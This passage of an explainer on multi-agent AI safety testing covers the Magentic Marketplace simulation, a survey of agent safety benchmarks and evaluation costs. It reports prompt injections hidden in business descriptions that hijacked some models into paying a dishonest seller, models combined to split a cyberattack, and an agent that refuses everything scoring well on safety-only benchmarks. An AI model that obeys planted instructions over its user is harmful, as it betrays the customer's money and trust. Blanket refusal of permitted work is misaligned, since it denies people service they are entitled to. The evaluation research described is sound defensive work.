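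Developers may be unwilling to share unreleased models with competitors, which would make it hard to test agents from different companies together before release, even though these agents will interact as soon as they are public. Hammond and colleagues suggest that governments could help arrange joint tests, for example through AI safety institutes.

### General ability spread across many agents

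A group may also be able to do things that none of its members can. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), by Tomašev and colleagues, suggests that artificial general intelligence could first appear as a "patchwork" of more limited agents with complementary skills. The agents might work together like employees of a firm or trade in a market, where prices would coordinate them without anyone in charge. The paper argues that most existing safety methods assume a single powerful system, so they could miss general ability that arises this way.

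Suppose five specialist agents can each do a different fifth of the tasks in a large collection, so each scores 20% alone. The group also scores 20% if each task goes to an agent at random, but it scores 100% if each task goes to the right specialist. Since the agents are the same, the difference comes entirely from how well the group directs its work. To measure this, a tester would have to give the tasks to the whole group, compare its score with the best member's, and repeat the test whenever the agents got a better way of finding one another.

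The hypothesis may be wrong, since a single model could become general first, but the test would still be useful for safety. Hammond and colleagues cite research in which people combined models that had each seemed safe alone, for example by splitting a cyberattack into steps. Developers who test only single models won't find dangerous abilities that depend on a combination.

### A simulated market

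*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) combines several of these ideas in a simulation, built mainly at Microsoft, of a market where AI agents buy from and sell to one another. Every customer has an assistant agent and every business has a service agent. The agents can search, send messages, make an offer, pay and check for new messages. At first the assistants don't know which businesses can meet a request or what those businesses charge, and the service agents don't know the customers' budgets, so the agents have to ask one another.

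The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses, either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. A customer might want a plate of flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The team generated all the customers, menus and prices artificially. It measured how well each customer did with the formula

*U* = *V* × *F* − *P*

- *U* is the customer's benefit from the purchase, in dollars.
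- *V* is what it is worth to the customer to get everything requested, set at twice the average price of the items.
- *F* is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 if it misses any.
- *P* is the price paid.

If the meal costs $10 on average, *V* is $20. A customer who pays $9 at a suitable restaurant gains $11. One who pays $8 at a restaurant without live music loses $8, because a partial match has no value. The market's consumer welfare is the sum of these results for all customers.

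Bansal and colleagues had no human shoppers to compare with the assistants, so they used the best possible purchase for each customer, which they could calculate because they knew every menu and price. They also compared the assistants with simpler rules, such as always choosing the cheapest restaurant with the right menu. When the market gave each assistant the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. When the assistants had to search for themselves, they did worse, though the commercial models still beat the cheapest-restaurant rule. Much of the loss therefore came from finding suitable businesses rather than from talking to them.

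When the number of search results given to the assistants rose from three to 100, consumer welfare fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its result may understate its ability. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they found.

The assistants also tended to accept the first offer they received. Depending on the model and the market, they chose it 60% to 100% of the time and almost never chose the third. Bansal and colleagues report that replying first gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage, although it was only 4.5-fold for GPT-4.1 in the contractor market. A tester could have found this habit by showing one agent three offers in a row, but testing a whole market also shows how it affects businesses. A restaurant would gain more by replying faster than by improving its food or cutting its prices.

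The simulation didn't show restaurants racing to reply first, because its agents couldn't learn from earlier sales. Such a race is a reasonable prediction that a longer simulation could test. The longer simulation could also test remedies, such as having the market's operator hold all offers for a minute and then deliver them together. The tester could measure whether customers get better meals as a result.

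In another experiment, some businesses put false claims in their descriptions, including invented awards, fake reviews and warnings about food poisoning at other restaurants. Others hid instructions telling any AI that read them to choose that business. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these tactics. GPT-4o and two small open-weight models were much more vulnerable, and hidden instructions often led them to send all their payments to the dishonest business.

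These models are now more than a year old, so their weaknesses may not persist in current ones. Unlike a real market, this one also has no reviews, refunds or returning customers, which could matter because all three would hurt a restaurant that lied about its awards. The results are best read as a list of things to check in a real market, and the method will probably stay useful longer than the numbers.

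### How few such tests exist

Magentic Marketplace is unusual. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) examined 40 safety benchmarks for agents from April 2023 to March 2026. Of these, 34 used a sandbox, an isolated environment with a limited imitation of real conditions. Four ran real tools in sealed-off containers, one used live systems, and one used a language model to simulate the tools. Nine of the 40 focused on interactions between agents, and all nine used sandboxes and gave the agents a fixed set of tools. None of the 40 tested how one agent's failure spreads to others in a system that people actually use.

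The count ends in March 2026, so it leaves out later work such as *Aligning AI Teams*, but that experiment also used simulated tasks. Part of the gap will probably remain, because deliberately starting a chain of failures in a working system could harm real customers. A company can instead introduce faults into a full copy of its system.

The few multi-agent benchmarks have already found problems that other tests would miss. One, AgentLeak, checks both the messages agents send one another and their final answers for private information. Li and colleagues report that checking only the answers would have missed 41.7% of the violations. Another, SafeAgents, found that on one set of tasks, attacks succeeded 62.5% of the time against a single agent and 83.7% of the time against a team with a central coordinator.

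Li and colleagues also argue that unrealistic tests make agents look safer than they are. In a benchmark with real tools, agents behaved unsafely in 50% to 86% of the tasks where safety was at stake. In another benchmark, where a language model imitated the tools, the figure was 23.9%. This comparison is weak because the benchmarks used different tasks and the 23.9% is the result for the safest agent tested. Measuring the effect of realism would require running the same agents on the same tasks with both real and imitated tools.

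The team also ran 12 models on four of the benchmarks and compared the rankings. Agreement was 0.10 on Kendall's *W*, a statistic that runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement). Claude Opus 4.6, for example, fully carried out only 6% of harmful requests from users, but hidden instructions in its data hijacked it in essentially every test. Grok 4.20 carried out 74% of the harmful requests and followed 40% of the hidden instructions. The low agreement is partly an artefact, because ten of the 11 models in the calculation scored zero on one benchmark and so could not be ranked against each other. Resisting a malicious user and ignoring a malicious web page are also different abilities. Even so, a company that averaged such results into a single safety score would hide which kinds of attack each model is vulnerable to.

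Another weakness is that 24 of the 40 benchmarks measure only safety. An agent that refuses every request would do very well on them. The shop would make the same mistake if it judged its fleet only by fraud losses, because a fleet that never paid a refund would score best. The shop also has to measure how many honest customers get their money back.

### Where task tests fit

System-level tests cost too much to run on every model a company might use, but a cheaper task test can first rule out models that can't do basic work, such as answering a simple request about a refund. Suppose the shop is considering ten models, and a task test costs $1,000 per model while a fleet simulation costs $50,000. Simulating all ten would cost $500,000. Running the task test on all ten and simulating only the best three would cost $160,000. The shop should simulate more than one model because the model that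 does best alone may not make the best team.

Task tests also help explain system-level results. If the fleet pays refunds it shouldn't, the shop can give the same requests to a single agent. If that agent makes the same mistake, the shop needs a better model or better instructions. If it doesn't, the fault probably lies in how the agents share work or information.

With this approach, the shop risks stopping after the first stage because it is cheap and gives a clear number. It may also set the pass mark too high and reject a model whose mistakes its employees would easily have caught. The shop should therefore use the task test only to remove clearly unsuitable models, and base its decision to launch on later evidence.

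Some of that evidence has to come from real use, because simulated customers may be clearer, more patient or less inventive than real ones. Hammond and colleagues call for studies of how well simulations match deployment. Fully measuring a real organisation is slow, as METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic show, but a pilot can check the most important assumptions. The shop could send 1% of its requests, or 100 a day, to the agents. If the agents pass on 9% of these to employees, instead of the 5% assumed in the simulation, the full fleet would pass on 900 difficult cases on an ordinary day, and the ten employees can handle only 600.

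A pilot of this size can't reproduce a surge, and it may be too small to attract a fraudster. The shop still needs the simulation to test both, using the pilot's figures instead of the original guesses. If 9% of cases are difficult, the first day of the surge would bring 2,700 difficult cases, and 2,100 of them would go unanswered.
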